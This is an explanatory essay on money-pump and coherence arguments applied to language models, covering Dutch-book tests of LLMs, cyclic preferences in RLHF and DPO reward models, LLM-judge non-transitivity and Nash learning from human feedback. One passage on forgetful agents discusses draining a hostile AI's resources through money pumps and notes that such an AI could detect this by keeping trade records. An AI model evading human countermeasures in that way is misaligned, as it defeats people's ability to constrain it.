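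The dispute is over Decision-Tree Separability, Gustafsson's name for the premise that what it is rational to choose now depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it turned down earlier. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions this premise and points out that an agent that can see the whole sequence could consider all of it when choosing.

Resolute choice is a better reply when the subject is AI. Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, but someone predicting AI behaviour needs to know what developers will build. A developer can give an agent a rule never to pay to return to something it gave up, whether or not the rule is rational. Such an agent would avoid the loss and still have cyclical preferences. But the rule also has to cover the upfront version, in which the agent pays without having given anything up first.

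### Agents that leave some options unranked

Thornley disputes the claim that mathematicians have proved any of this. The most cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It doesn't mention losses or dominated strategies. Yudkowsky relies more on Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which does concern dominated strategies, but according to Thornley, that theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Yudkowsky also admits in a note that the essay's examples are intuitive arguments, not proofs.

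The link between incoherence and loss therefore depends on money pumps, and Thornley argues that they fail to justify completeness. This axiom requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. Thornley's counterexample is someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. They prefer neither, and still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

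A seller might try to exploit the gap by swapping the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against the owner's preferences, but together they cost the owner a dollar. Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. An owner who follows this rule and has given up the egg will refuse the egg minus a dollar. Thornley shows that an agent that knows the offers in advance can always follow the rule without acting against any of its preferences. Such an agent can avoid every pump of this kind without having a utility function.

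The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, so it doesn't apply to an agent with cyclic preferences. Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences doesn't assume completeness. Thornley's objection therefore doesn't affect that argument, but it does show that an agent that can't be exploited need not maximise expected utility.

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) suggests that an agent with gaps in its preferences might internally be a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any trade. Suppose one trade raises the first member's utility by 3 and lowers the second's by 1, and another does the reverse. The committee rejects both, and nobody can pump it, because no member accepts a loss.

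Wentworth and David Lorell gave the counterargument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). If the members expect both kinds of trade, they can agree beforehand to accept both, and each gains 2 units overall. The more agreements like this a committee makes, the more it behaves like a single agent maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The pressure towards a utility function comes from missed gains, not exploitation, and it is strong only if the members can foresee the trades and keep their promises.

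Tests on language models rarely distinguish a gap from indifference. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o was indifferent between 3,000 dollars and a car, partly because it showed a clear preference when the sum was much larger or smaller. But a model with a gap would also show a preference if the sum changed enough. Offering 3,050 dollars would be a better test, because a model that still showed no preference would probably have a gap.

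### When the menu gives a reason to choose differently

Sen argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do. A polite guest may refuse the last slice of cake but take the same slice if there is another on the plate. Someone may accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but go home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Both people violate the contraction condition, but neither has made a mistake. The longer menu changes what taking the slice means for the guest and gives the visitor information about the host.

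*Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* gives an example in which an added option changes a choice purely by providing information. A bettor can choose a 10-pound bet that 1 + 1 = 2 or a 30-pound bet that the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in the digit 1. The second bet looks unlikely to win, so the bettor takes the first. The bettor is then offered a third option, a 20-pound bet that 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173. The bettor guesses that this equation is probably true and switches to the 30-pound bet, since 71, the smallest of the three factors, ends in 1.

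A reply to that post points out that the bettor would now make the same choice even if the third bet disappeared. Researchers can therefore test whether a third option gives the chooser information or merely sways the choice by showing all three options first and then offering only two. If the chooser learned something from the third option, removing it won't reverse the choice, and the seller in the decoy pump can't charge for switching back.

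The polite guest is a harder case. A host could charge the guest for a slice while another remains, remove the other slice, and then charge again to take back the guest's slice, which is now the last one. But removing the other slice made the guest's slice worse by the guest's own standards, so the guest pays the second time for the same reason anyone would pay to get rid of something a seller had spoiled after the sale.

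The guest's choices become consistent if "the last slice" and "a slice with another left" count as different options. The philosopher John Broome examined the limits of redescribing options this way, using an example that Gustafsson also discusses. A man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. The cycle disappears if "home" and "home as a coward" count as different options.

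But every cycle can be removed in this way. The academic could claim that contract A is one thing when the alternative is B and another when it is C, and then no behaviour would violate transitivity. Broome therefore treats two outcomes as different only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson uses a similar rule and concludes that the man may care about cowardice but not about the mere fact that some other option was available. Such rules keep the axioms from becoming empty, but applying the axioms then requires a judgement about what an agent may reasonably care about.

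For language models, some of these judgements are easy. An option's position in a list gives no reason to prefer it, and neither does an unrelated label of the kind that shifted Jev's odds. A paraphrase of an existing label, however, justifies moving some probability.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah applies the same worry to whole histories of behaviour, in an argument that Grace (2021) sets out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. He argues that any sequence of actions maximises some utility function, namely one that rates that exact sequence above all others. An agent that only twitches could be maximising its preference for twitching. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home may have wanted to spend a few days there, so the two payments don't show that they fell for a money pump. We therefore can't predict how an agent will behave just from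 knowing that it maximises expected utility, or conclude that it will pursue goals in the ordinary sense.

Grace nevertheless thinks that coherence arguments point to a force in that direction. There is good reason to agree in part, because an agent that cares about money, time or energy across many situations loses something when its choices run in a circle, and a developer who wants results will try to correct this. But the force depends on the agent already having goals of this kind, so it can't create them in an agent that has none.

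### Has anyone pumped a language model?

According to *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), Chadwick and colleagues observed in 2025 that a series of trades, known as a money pump, can exploit intransitive preferences in language models. Andrews's summary doesn't make clear whether models carried out the trades and lost money, or whether the researchers inferred from the models' answers which trades they would accept. A model whose answers imply that it would accept every trade might still refuse the last one once the earlier trades showed where the series was leading.

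Researchers have measured coherence in more detail for beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and a person is open to one if their probabilities are inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, putting each question in a separate session. In one of the worst cases, a model gave 40.0% to one range of returns, 38.3% to the range above it, and 81.7% to the two ranges combined, instead of their sum of 78.3%. Someone betting on each narrow range and against the combined one at these odds would gain about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock did.

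Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest guaranteed profit over 14 such questions. It averaged 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B and 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more coherent probabilities tended to make more accurate forecasts (rank correlation 0.91). Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the profit tenfold. The bets were hypothetical, and consistent probabilities do not guarantee consistent preferences.

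*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes a scheme closely related to the decoy pump. Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 60% when asked in one format and 40% when asked in another. A bettor can buy a one-dollar bet on the statement for 40 cents, sell the same bet for 60 cents, and keep 20 cents whether or not the statement is true. The paper shows that even a model that predicted its training text perfectly could be exploited this way, because the format of a question in that text may be a clue to the answer its author would give. A user can choose any format, so the format of a user's question is no clue to the answer.

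A trader could also exploit a model whose choices between gambles conflict with the prices it puts on them. In the experiment on choosing and pricing, four models from 2026 often chose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose such a model owns the riskier gamble and prices it at 5 dollars and the safer one at 4. A trader could give it the safer gamble in exchange for the riskier one, buy the safer one back for 4 dollars, and sell it the riskier one for 5. The model would end up with its original gamble and a dollar less. This assumes that the model would buy a gamble at its selling price. The models were asked only for selling prices, and people usually demand more to sell something than they would pay for it.

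Economists use the Money Pump Index to measure how much an agent could lose through cycles in its choices, which a count of the cycles doesn't show. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) explains the index with an imaginary shopper. On one visit, the shopper spends 11 dollars on a basket when another basket costs 8. On a second visit, with different prices, they buy that other basket for 9 dollars when the first would cost 7. A trader who had bought the cheaper basket each time and exchanged it for the one the shopper wanted would have made 3 dollars on the first visit and 2 on the second. The index is 5 dollars out of the 20 that the shopper spent, or 25%. Applied to shopping agents, it would separate cycles that cost a few cents from those that cause larger losses.

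### Agents that forget

A money pump only works if something carries over from one trade to the next. A model that answers a questionnaire in separate conversations has no possessions to lose, and none of its choices affects the next, so it can't be pumped even if its answers contain a cycle.

When a company gives a model access to an account, the balance carries over between conversations even if the model's memory doesn't. A seller could then make each offer in a new conversation, so that the model would see only what it owns now and what the seller proposes. It couldn't follow Thornley's rule, because it wouldn't know what it had turned down, and it couldn't keep to a plan it had forgotten. Even a reasonable response to new information could cost it money. If the bettor forgot the factors of 1,019,489 after each conversation, removing the third bet would send them back to their first choice.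 The loss would fall on the user or company that owns the account, which is why Buchanan and Foster describe cycling as a financial liability for whoever delegates decisions to a model.

By the usual standard in philosophy, this kind of exploitation proves little about the model's preferences. Gustafsson requires that the exploiter know nothing relevant that the agent doesn't, and Rabinowicz's bookie likewise knows no more than the agent. A seller who remembers the earlier trades knows more than a model that doesn't. But the company that owns the account still loses money. It could reduce the risk by putting a record of past trades into each prompt, though this may not be enough, because the mostly small models that Song and colleagues tested became less consistent when they could see their recent choices.

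Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that cycles across separate prompts are unavoidable because a language model picks the words most likely to follow the prompt, while an agent in the usual sense picks the action with the highest expected value. Picking the most probable answer can produce a cycle, as it does in Condorcet's example when the three rankings are equally probable.

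This kind of uncertainty does not always produce a cycle. If one ranking has more than half the probability, the most probable choice from every pair agrees with it. Goldstein's argument also assumes that the model's token probabilities follow from the meaning of the text, which is false for models that change their answers when the options swap places. Goldstein accepts that a model might avoid the problem within a single conversation, where it can consider its earlier answers. Each conversation might then contain something like a coherent agent, even if the model as a whole is not one.

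Goldstein also suggests that people might use this weakness to defend themselves against a hostile AI, by using money pumps to take away its resources. This would work only until the AI noticed its losses. It could detect them by keeping a record of its trades, and the most dangerous systems would be the most likely to do so.

### Does capability bring coherence?

More capable models produce fewer cycles, as the coherence argument predicts, but firmer answers, weaker position bias and written reasoning could each explain much of the drop, and none of these involves avoiding losses. The models in these experiments lost nothing by having a cycle, so the results don't test the argument's reason for expecting coherence.

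That reason holds only if some process removes preferences that lose money. Training could remove them if developers rewarded agents for profits in settings where other traders tried to exploit them. Training to predict text gives no such reward, as the example with two question formats illustrates. Gustafsson sets aside how often an agent will meet a money pump, because he holds that rationality shouldn't depend on luck. But the frequency matters when forecasting how real AI systems will behave, since an agent that never meets a pump has no losses to learn from.

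A capable agent might also notice a cycle and repair it without losing money. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a way to test this. The researcher gives a language model a problem involving several resources, asks which of each pair it prefers, and looks for cycles. The researcher then asks the model whether it wants to change its preferences to remove a particular cycle. If more capable models removed more of their cycles, that would support the argument more directly than a falling cycle rate does, especially if their later choices matched the repair.

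Even an absence of cycles would not show that capable agents must be coherent. An agent with preferential gaps can lack a utility function even if its preferences contain no cycles. A model can also rank every pair consistently and still set prices that contradict its choices.

Menu effects are evidence that today's models don't maximise one fixed utility function over the options as researchers describe them. They are weaker evidence against the forecast for future models. The argument implies only that capable agents will lose the inconsistencies that leave them worse off, and a shift in the odds that never changes which option an agent takes does it no harm. Only decoys that reverse a choice are therefore relevant to the forecast, and researchers have tested those mostly on models from 2023 or earlier. The portfolio study included newer models, but its IIA scores measure shifts in the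 odds, not reversals.

Researchers could test this directly by giving models of different capability a real budget and offering them a series of paid swaps, some built from cycles in each model's own earlier choices and some from decoys. Each model would trade once with a record of its past trades and once without. The researchers could then subtract what a consistent but equally noisy chooser would lose from each model's losses, and check whether the remainder shrinks as capability rises.

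## What reward models assume about menus and cycles

Developers train language models as if the people judging their answers shared a single utility function. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, turns people's comparisons of answers into a score for every possible answer and then trains the model to earn high scores. No set of scores can represent a cycle or a menu effect, so it matters how training handles raters whose choices show these patterns.

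### From comparisons to a trained model

The method has four steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to each of many prompts.
2. A rater picks the better answer in each pair.
3. The developer trains a reward model on these choices. It reads a prompt and one answer, and returns a score r.
4. The developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour.

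Step 3 fits the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The training does this by minimising a loss:

loss = −Σ ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))), where the sum runs over all comparisons.

A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the winner scores 2 points above the loser, 0.69 if they score the same, and 2.13 if the winner scores 2 points below the loser.

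Transitivity enters at this step because each answer gets a single number. IIA enters because the reward model scores each answer without seeing the others. If raters choose from a longer menu, the loss uses Luce's rule, with exp(r) as each answer's strength:

loss = −Σ ln(exp(r(chosen)) / Σ exp(r(y))), where the inner sum runs over every answer y on the menu.

The assumption applies to the answers the rater compares, not to options listed in the prompt. If a prompt lists three nurses, the reward model receives the whole list and can score the reply "A" differently than if the prompt listed two. So this kind of training can still produce a language model that responds to decoys.

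In step 4, let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and let β be the weight of the penalty. The best possible result is a model with these probabilities:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

A small β magnifies small differences in score. A lead of 0.29 means raters prefer the higher-scoring answer only 57% of the time, but with β = 0.05 it multiplies the odds of the model giving that answer rather than the other by more than 300.

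Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula above to express the score through the language model's own probabilities:

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β ln Z

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two scores. The developer can then put the remaining terms into the loss from step 3 and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) prove in *RLHF and IIA* that DPO and the two-stage method have the same optimum whenever a best-fitting set of scores exists. DPO removes a stage of training but keeps the same assumptions about the raters.

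### What the fit does with a cycle

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, as in Condorcet's example. If they compare each pair 300 times, every answer wins 200 times against one rival and 100 times against the other, for 300 wins in 600 comparisons. The scores that minimize the loss must correctly predict each answer's total number of wins. Equal scores do this, so the fit gives all three answers the same score.

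The strength of the cycle doesn't affect the scores. If each preference held 99% of the time, every answer would still win half its comparisons, and the scores would match those from raters with no preferences. Step 4 would then leave the odds between the three answers unchanged from the original model.

An uneven cycle can do more harm, because the fit may reverse some of the preferences. In this example, raters compare each pair equally often:

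| Comparison | Raters | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 67% |
| B over C | 55% | 42% |
| C over A | 55% | 42% |

A wins the most comparisons overall and B the fewest, so the fit ranks them A, C, B. This ranking contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that other ways of assigning scores can't avoid the problem. By their definition, a reward model captures the raters' preferences if, for any two answers, the one that a majority prefers has the higher score. This requires much less than the Bradley–Terry model does, because the size of the majority doesn't matter. Even so, if there are no ties, such a reward model exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

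Tversky's point about one person's utility scale therefore holds for majorities too. If the majority preferences contain no cycle, some answer must beat all the others. A developer could give that answer the top score and repeat the procedure with the rest.

The theorem guarantees that suitable scores exist when there is no cycle, but a Bradley–Terry fit may not produce them. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two. But A beats B by five votes to none, so A gets seven votes in total and C gets six. The fit therefore puts A first and predicts that A would beat C 58% of the time, although only 40% of the raters prefer A to C.

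Putting A first is defensible, since no rater ranks it last and two rank C last. But A leads only because the menu includes B, which no rater ranks first. If the raters had compared only A and C, C would have scored higher.

### How likely cycles are

Liu and colleagues drew random mixes of the six possible rankings of three answers and found a majority cycle in about 6% of them. With more answers, cycles become almost certain. If at least three raters each rank n answers at random, then

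P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

A rough calculation for three raters shows that cycles become more likely as the number of answers grows. If each rater ranks three answers at random, the majority preferences form a cycle one time in 18. If we split n answers into n/3 separate triads, the chance that none of them contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). That is 56% for 30 answers and 0.3% for 300, even without counting the other possible triads.

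Real raters agree more than this. The bound still holds, with different constants, when some answers are more popular than others, as long as their strengths stay within fixed limits. But it concerns whether there is a cycle anywhere among the answers, and a cycle among poor answers does little harm if one good answer beats them all. Under the same assumptions, the chance that such an answer exists also falls towards zero, but slowly. For three raters, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

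Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in practice raters usually rank only a few answers and developers stop training before reaching the optimum. If each prompt has only one pair of answers, the data can't contain a cycle. The reward model has to generalise from comparisons on other prompts, where cyclical preferences would look like noise.

### Near-copies on the menu

Longer menus can distort a reward model's fit even if every rater is consistent. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of raters prefer one kind of answer, 40% prefer another, and no rater minds which answer of their preferred kind they get. The menu has two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits evenly between its two near-identical answers, as bus passengers do between red and blue buses, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%.

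Luce's rule can match these shares only if the less popular kind has the higher score, by ln(0.40/0.30) = 0.29. With only one of each kind on the menu, the popular kind would have scored higher by ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. The extra copy reverses the learned preference, and step 4 then trains the language model to write the kind that most raters like less.

In this setting, the fit gives a kind of answer the higher score only if raters choose it more often than its share of the menu. Only menus that contain both kinds affect the result. If the original model writes the popular kind with probability q, that kind's average share of those menus is 1/2 for menus of two and (1 + q)/3 for menus of three. For menus of four with q = 0.8, the share is 66%, so a kind that 60% of raters prefer would get the lower score. This failure is more likely when the model already writes mostly good answers, because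 it fills the menu with near-copies of them.

Xu and colleagues reproduced the failure with a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The only prompt was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", which GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 in more detail. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one otherwise. These simulated raters picked GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, whether the menu had one answer from each model or three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5.

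After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test comparisons. After training on menus of four, it did so in fewer than 50%. GPT-4's answers had won 70% of the choices, which was less than their 75% share of the menu. A menu with two answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5 should have given the right result, because 70% is more than two-thirds. The failure therefore depends on the mix of answers as well as the length of the menu.

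The two-stage method and DPO have this problem only when raters choose among three or more answers. Two less common methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, can fail even on pairs, because they compare the answers' probabilities without dividing by the original model's probabilities. Suppose the popular kind of answer has 10 possible wordings and the other kind has 100. To match a 60:40 preference, inclusive learning makes each popular wording 1.5 times as probable as each of the others. The model then gives a popular answer only 15 times in 115, or 13% of the time. Because a long answer can be worded in more ways than a short one, Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour long answers.

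They suggest that splitting a choice from a longer menu into several pairs might be more robust. In their three-answer example, splitting wouldn't help if raters name only a favourite. If the favourite counts as the winner against each of the others, the unpopular answer beats each popular one by 40 wins to 30, so the scores stay the same. Full rankings would solve the problem, because 60% of raters would place both popular answers above the unpopular one.

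### When a language model is the rater

Developers often replace human raters with an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers. Others use such judges to rank finished models. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested two judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares different models' answers to the same instructions. The researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the judge's preferences.

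GPT-4-Turbo, judging answers from three models, gave non-transitive preferences on 4.0% of instructions when the models differed widely in ability and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23% regardless of the gap, not much better than the 25% expected from coin flips. Asking the judge to reason first reduced position bias but made its preferences less transitive.

AlpacaEval normally ranks models by how often they beat one fixed baseline model. The researchers tried each of 20 models as the baseline, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the models held the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% held the same place in any two rankings.

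These changes came from win rates that no single set of scores could fit. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half their comparisons with the other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. The two therefore tie when GPT-4o is the baseline, but GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher when Claude 3 Opus is. Cycles among the models weren't the cause, because none remained after averaging over all the instructions. The 20% and 61% figures may overstate the problem, because they count a move of one place the same as a move of ten.

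Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.814 to 0.950. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores removed the need for a baseline and raised the correlation further, to 0.964. Length bias therefore distorted the ranking much more than the choice of baseline did.

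In training, a judge usually compares answers from a single model, which tend to be closer in quality than answers from different models. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 judges on both kinds of comparison, using 650 questions with six answers each. Inconsistency was about 200% higher when all six answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash than when they came from six models of varying ability. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of these harder cases.

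Much of this inconsistency comes from verdicts that change when the answers swap places, so it doesn't measure how often verdicts form cycles. People can be just as unreliable. On complex tasks, human raters changed their verdicts when the answers were swapped on up to 33% of pairs.

As with the sets of moral choices, the cycle rate depends on whether one counts triads or whole prompts. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When they judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triads formed a cycle, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. Each document had 56 triads, so if cycles occurred independently, Llama 3.1 70B's rate of 0.8% would put at least one cycle in 36% of documents. The actual figure was 33%. For Mistral Small, the same calculation gives 90%, but the actual figure was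 50% because its cycles were concentrated in fewer documents. In the worst document, 30% of the triads formed a cycle.

The same caution applies to *Back to Blackwell* (2026), in which Zhang, Yu and colleagues examined Qwen3-14B, a judge that they also used in training. On 100 prompts, cycles were frequent once the judge compared enough answers to the same prompt. Judging each item on a checklist separately made cycles rarer but didn't eliminate them. They argue that a model trained on cyclic preferences has no well-defined best behaviour to learn. That follows if every answer loses to some other answer, as they found on some prompts, but not if the cycle involves only weaker answers.

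### Is one score good enough?

A defender of reward models can accept all this and still argue that a score only needs to be right about the comparisons that matter. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) makes this argument for LLM judges. Reversing one verdict changes the Bradley–Terry loss by exactly the gap between the two scores. In the earlier example, where the gap was 2, the loss from one comparison rose from 0.13 to 2.13. If two answers have nearly the same score, a reversed verdict barely changes the loss, and over many comparisons such errors tend to cancel.

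Brocai and Becker tested six judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, on 200 school texts and 200 student essays that people had already rated. None of the judges produced a cycle. In most of the non-transitive triads, the judge treated A and B as tied and B and C as tied, but preferred one of A and C to the other. That is reasonable if each of the first two differences is too small to notice. However, they counted any verdict that changed with the order of the texts as a tie, which removes many potential cycles from the count.

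Judges that more often gave the same verdict in both orders, on pairs that people rated far apart, also ranked items more like people did, with a correlation of 0.90. When consistency was measured on all pairs, the correlation was 0.56, which was not statistically significant with only 12 combinations of judge and data set. On the school-text pairs, Gemma 3 4B was consistent 22% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 78%, yet Gemma's ranking was almost as accurate as GPT-5.4-nano's.

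Gupta and Kumar reversed the smallest set of verdicts that would remove every cycle, then compared the repaired rankings with human ones. The repair improved the match for one judge, worsened it for another and made no difference for the other two. If cycles had badly distorted the scores, removing them should have helped more.

A low cycle rate alone doesn't make the scores trustworthy, though. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge that put the options in random order and based every comparison on that order would never produce a cycle. But its ranking would change from run to run. When they had three models decide who should get housing support or emergency care first, Llama's comparisons contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed the least between runs.

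The defence works best for ranking answers or models that differ clearly in quality. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more when the candidates are similar, as they often are in training. With a small β, step 4 also turns a slight lead in score into a strong tendency to give one answer, so an error that barely affects a ranking can greatly change what the model writes. Random errors may still cancel out, but errors from near-copies or an uneven cycle won't, because more data of the same kind only makes the wrong order look more certain.

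A developer can check for such errors by sampling prompts, generating three answers to each, and asking several raters to compare all three pairs. If the fitted scores rarely contradict a clear majority of raters, cycles matter little for that training run. The answers should come from the model being trained, since answers from models of very different ability would make the scores look more accurate than they are.

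## Training on preferences that have no single ranking

A developer who finds a cycle in the raters' choices can leave it in the data and change the goal of training. The usual goal is to give the answer with the highest score, which requires a ranking. Training can instead be set up as a game in which two language models answer the same prompt and a rater picks the better answer. The goal is then a model that no opponent beats more than half the time. Such a model exists even if every answer loses to some other answer, provided the model can give different answers to the same prompt.

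### The game and its solution

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A beats B in 90% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 70%. If a model always gives the same answer, an opponent can win most comparisons by always giving the one that beats it. The solution is for the model to choose among the answers at random, with probabilities set so that no answer beats it more than half the time.

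When three answers form a cycle, each answer's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, where the margin is the winner's rate minus the loser's. A beats B by 0.8, B beats C by 0.2 and C beats A by 0.4, so the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 0.2 : 0.4 : 0.8, or 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

| Answer | Against A (1/7) | Against B (2/7) | Against C (4/7) | Win rate against the mixture |
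|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | (0.5 + 1.8 + 1.2) / 7 = 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | (0.1 + 1.0 + 2.4) / 7 = 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | (0.7 + 0.8 + 2.0) / 7 = 0.5 |

Every answer ties with the mixture, so an opponent can't gain an advantage by choosing any of them, or by mixing them.

A Bradley–Terry fit would rank A first, because A's win rates against the other two add up to 1.2, compared with 1.1 for C and 0.7 for B. The game gives A the smallest weight. A's total is high because it beats B so often, but that helps only when the opponent gives B, and an opponent facing a lot of A would give C.

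Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that this solution is the maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s. If one answer beats every other, the rule always picks it. In the earlier example with five raters, the game picks C, which three of the five preferred to everything else, while a Bradley–Terry fit put A first.

### Nash learning from human feedback

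A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training language models towards the equilibrium of this game:

1. The developer trains a preference model on the raters' comparisons. It reads a prompt and two answers, and returns the probability that a rater would prefer the first.
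2. The language model answers a prompt, and an opponent answers the same prompt.
3. The probability that the model's answer wins becomes its reward, minus a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour.
4. The developer updates the model and the opponent, and repeats steps 2 and 3.

The preference model can represent a cycle because it takes both answers as input together. It also depends less than a reward model does on which answers the raters compared.

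If the model plays against its current self, it may cycle between answers. In the example, a model that mostly gives A learns to give C, then B, then A again. Its average over training can approach the solution even if its latest version doesn't. Munos and colleagues therefore used a blend of the current and original models as the opponent. They proved that the latest version then approaches the solution, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates. The proof covers an idealised model that can adjust the probability of each answer separately.

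With the penalty included, the solution π* has a familiar form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(w(y)/β) / Z

The only change from the formula for reward models is that w(y), the rate at which answer y beats π* itself, replaces the score.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising texts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Their best version beat a model trained with an ordinary reward model 59.8% of the time. The version trained by pure self-play won 48.9% of its comparisons with that model, and the version trained against the fixed original model won 14.8%. They warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality. They also didn't check whether the gains came from prompts with cyclic preferences.

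### A model that plays itself

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the game needs only one player. Two players that start identical and learn by the same rule always get the same feedback, so they stay identical and one is redundant. Their method, self-play preference optimisation, uses no reward model. The model produces several answers, a judge compares them, and each answer's reward is the share of the others it beats. The average of all the versions of the model produced during training approaches the game's solution.

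The experiments used simple choices and simulated robots, not language models. In one, three groups of raters each had consistent preferences, but their pooled preferences formed a cycle. Self-play found almost exactly the right mixture of options, whereas training with a reward model usually ended with one option chosen every time. In another, a simulated four-legged robot moved on a plane where each position ranked below those slightly further round a circle. During training the robot moved in full circles, so its average behaviour was close to the solution but its behaviour at any one time was not.

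When Swamy and colleagues reversed some of the verdicts at random, self-play matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others, probably because a reward model averages out random errors. This is a real drawback for language models, since many of the cycles in their choices come from noise.

Later work applies the idea at larger scale. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports that the largest run of one such method, Direct Nash Optimization, raised a 7-billion-parameter model to a 33% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, corrected for response length. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the training comparisons and supplied example answers, so some of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in plain self-play and presents a modified version, Nash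 Prox, to correct it.

### When the solution keeps several answers

Supporters hope these methods will preserve a range of views where training on a reward model would leave only one. Liu and colleagues showed that, if there are no ties and the penalty is negligible, the solution mixes answers exactly when no single answer beats all the others, and that the mix then includes at least three answers.

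The game protects minority views only when no answer beats all the others, even by a narrow majority. A cycle among some of the answers isn't enough. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle, but 53%, 52% and 51% of raters prefer a fourth answer to each of them. The solution gives the fourth answer every time, even though nearly half the raters prefer the alternative in each comparison.

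Such winners become rare as the number of possible answers grows, if raters' rankings are partly random in the way Liu and colleagues assume. The result holds even if almost half of the raters have arbitrary rankings. It is less relevant to a factual question, where most raters will prefer a correct answer to any wrong one.

When the solution does mix answers, its weights change gradually as the population of raters changes. In an example from Munos and colleagues, each of three types of rater has a firm view on one pair of answers and no preference on the other two pairs. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the raters, the game gives the three answers weights of 34%, 34% and 32%, while a reward model with a negligible penalty always gives the first answer. If the shares change to 35%, 32.5% and 32.5%, the game's weights become 32.5%, 32.5% and 35%, but the reward model switches entirely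 to the second answer.

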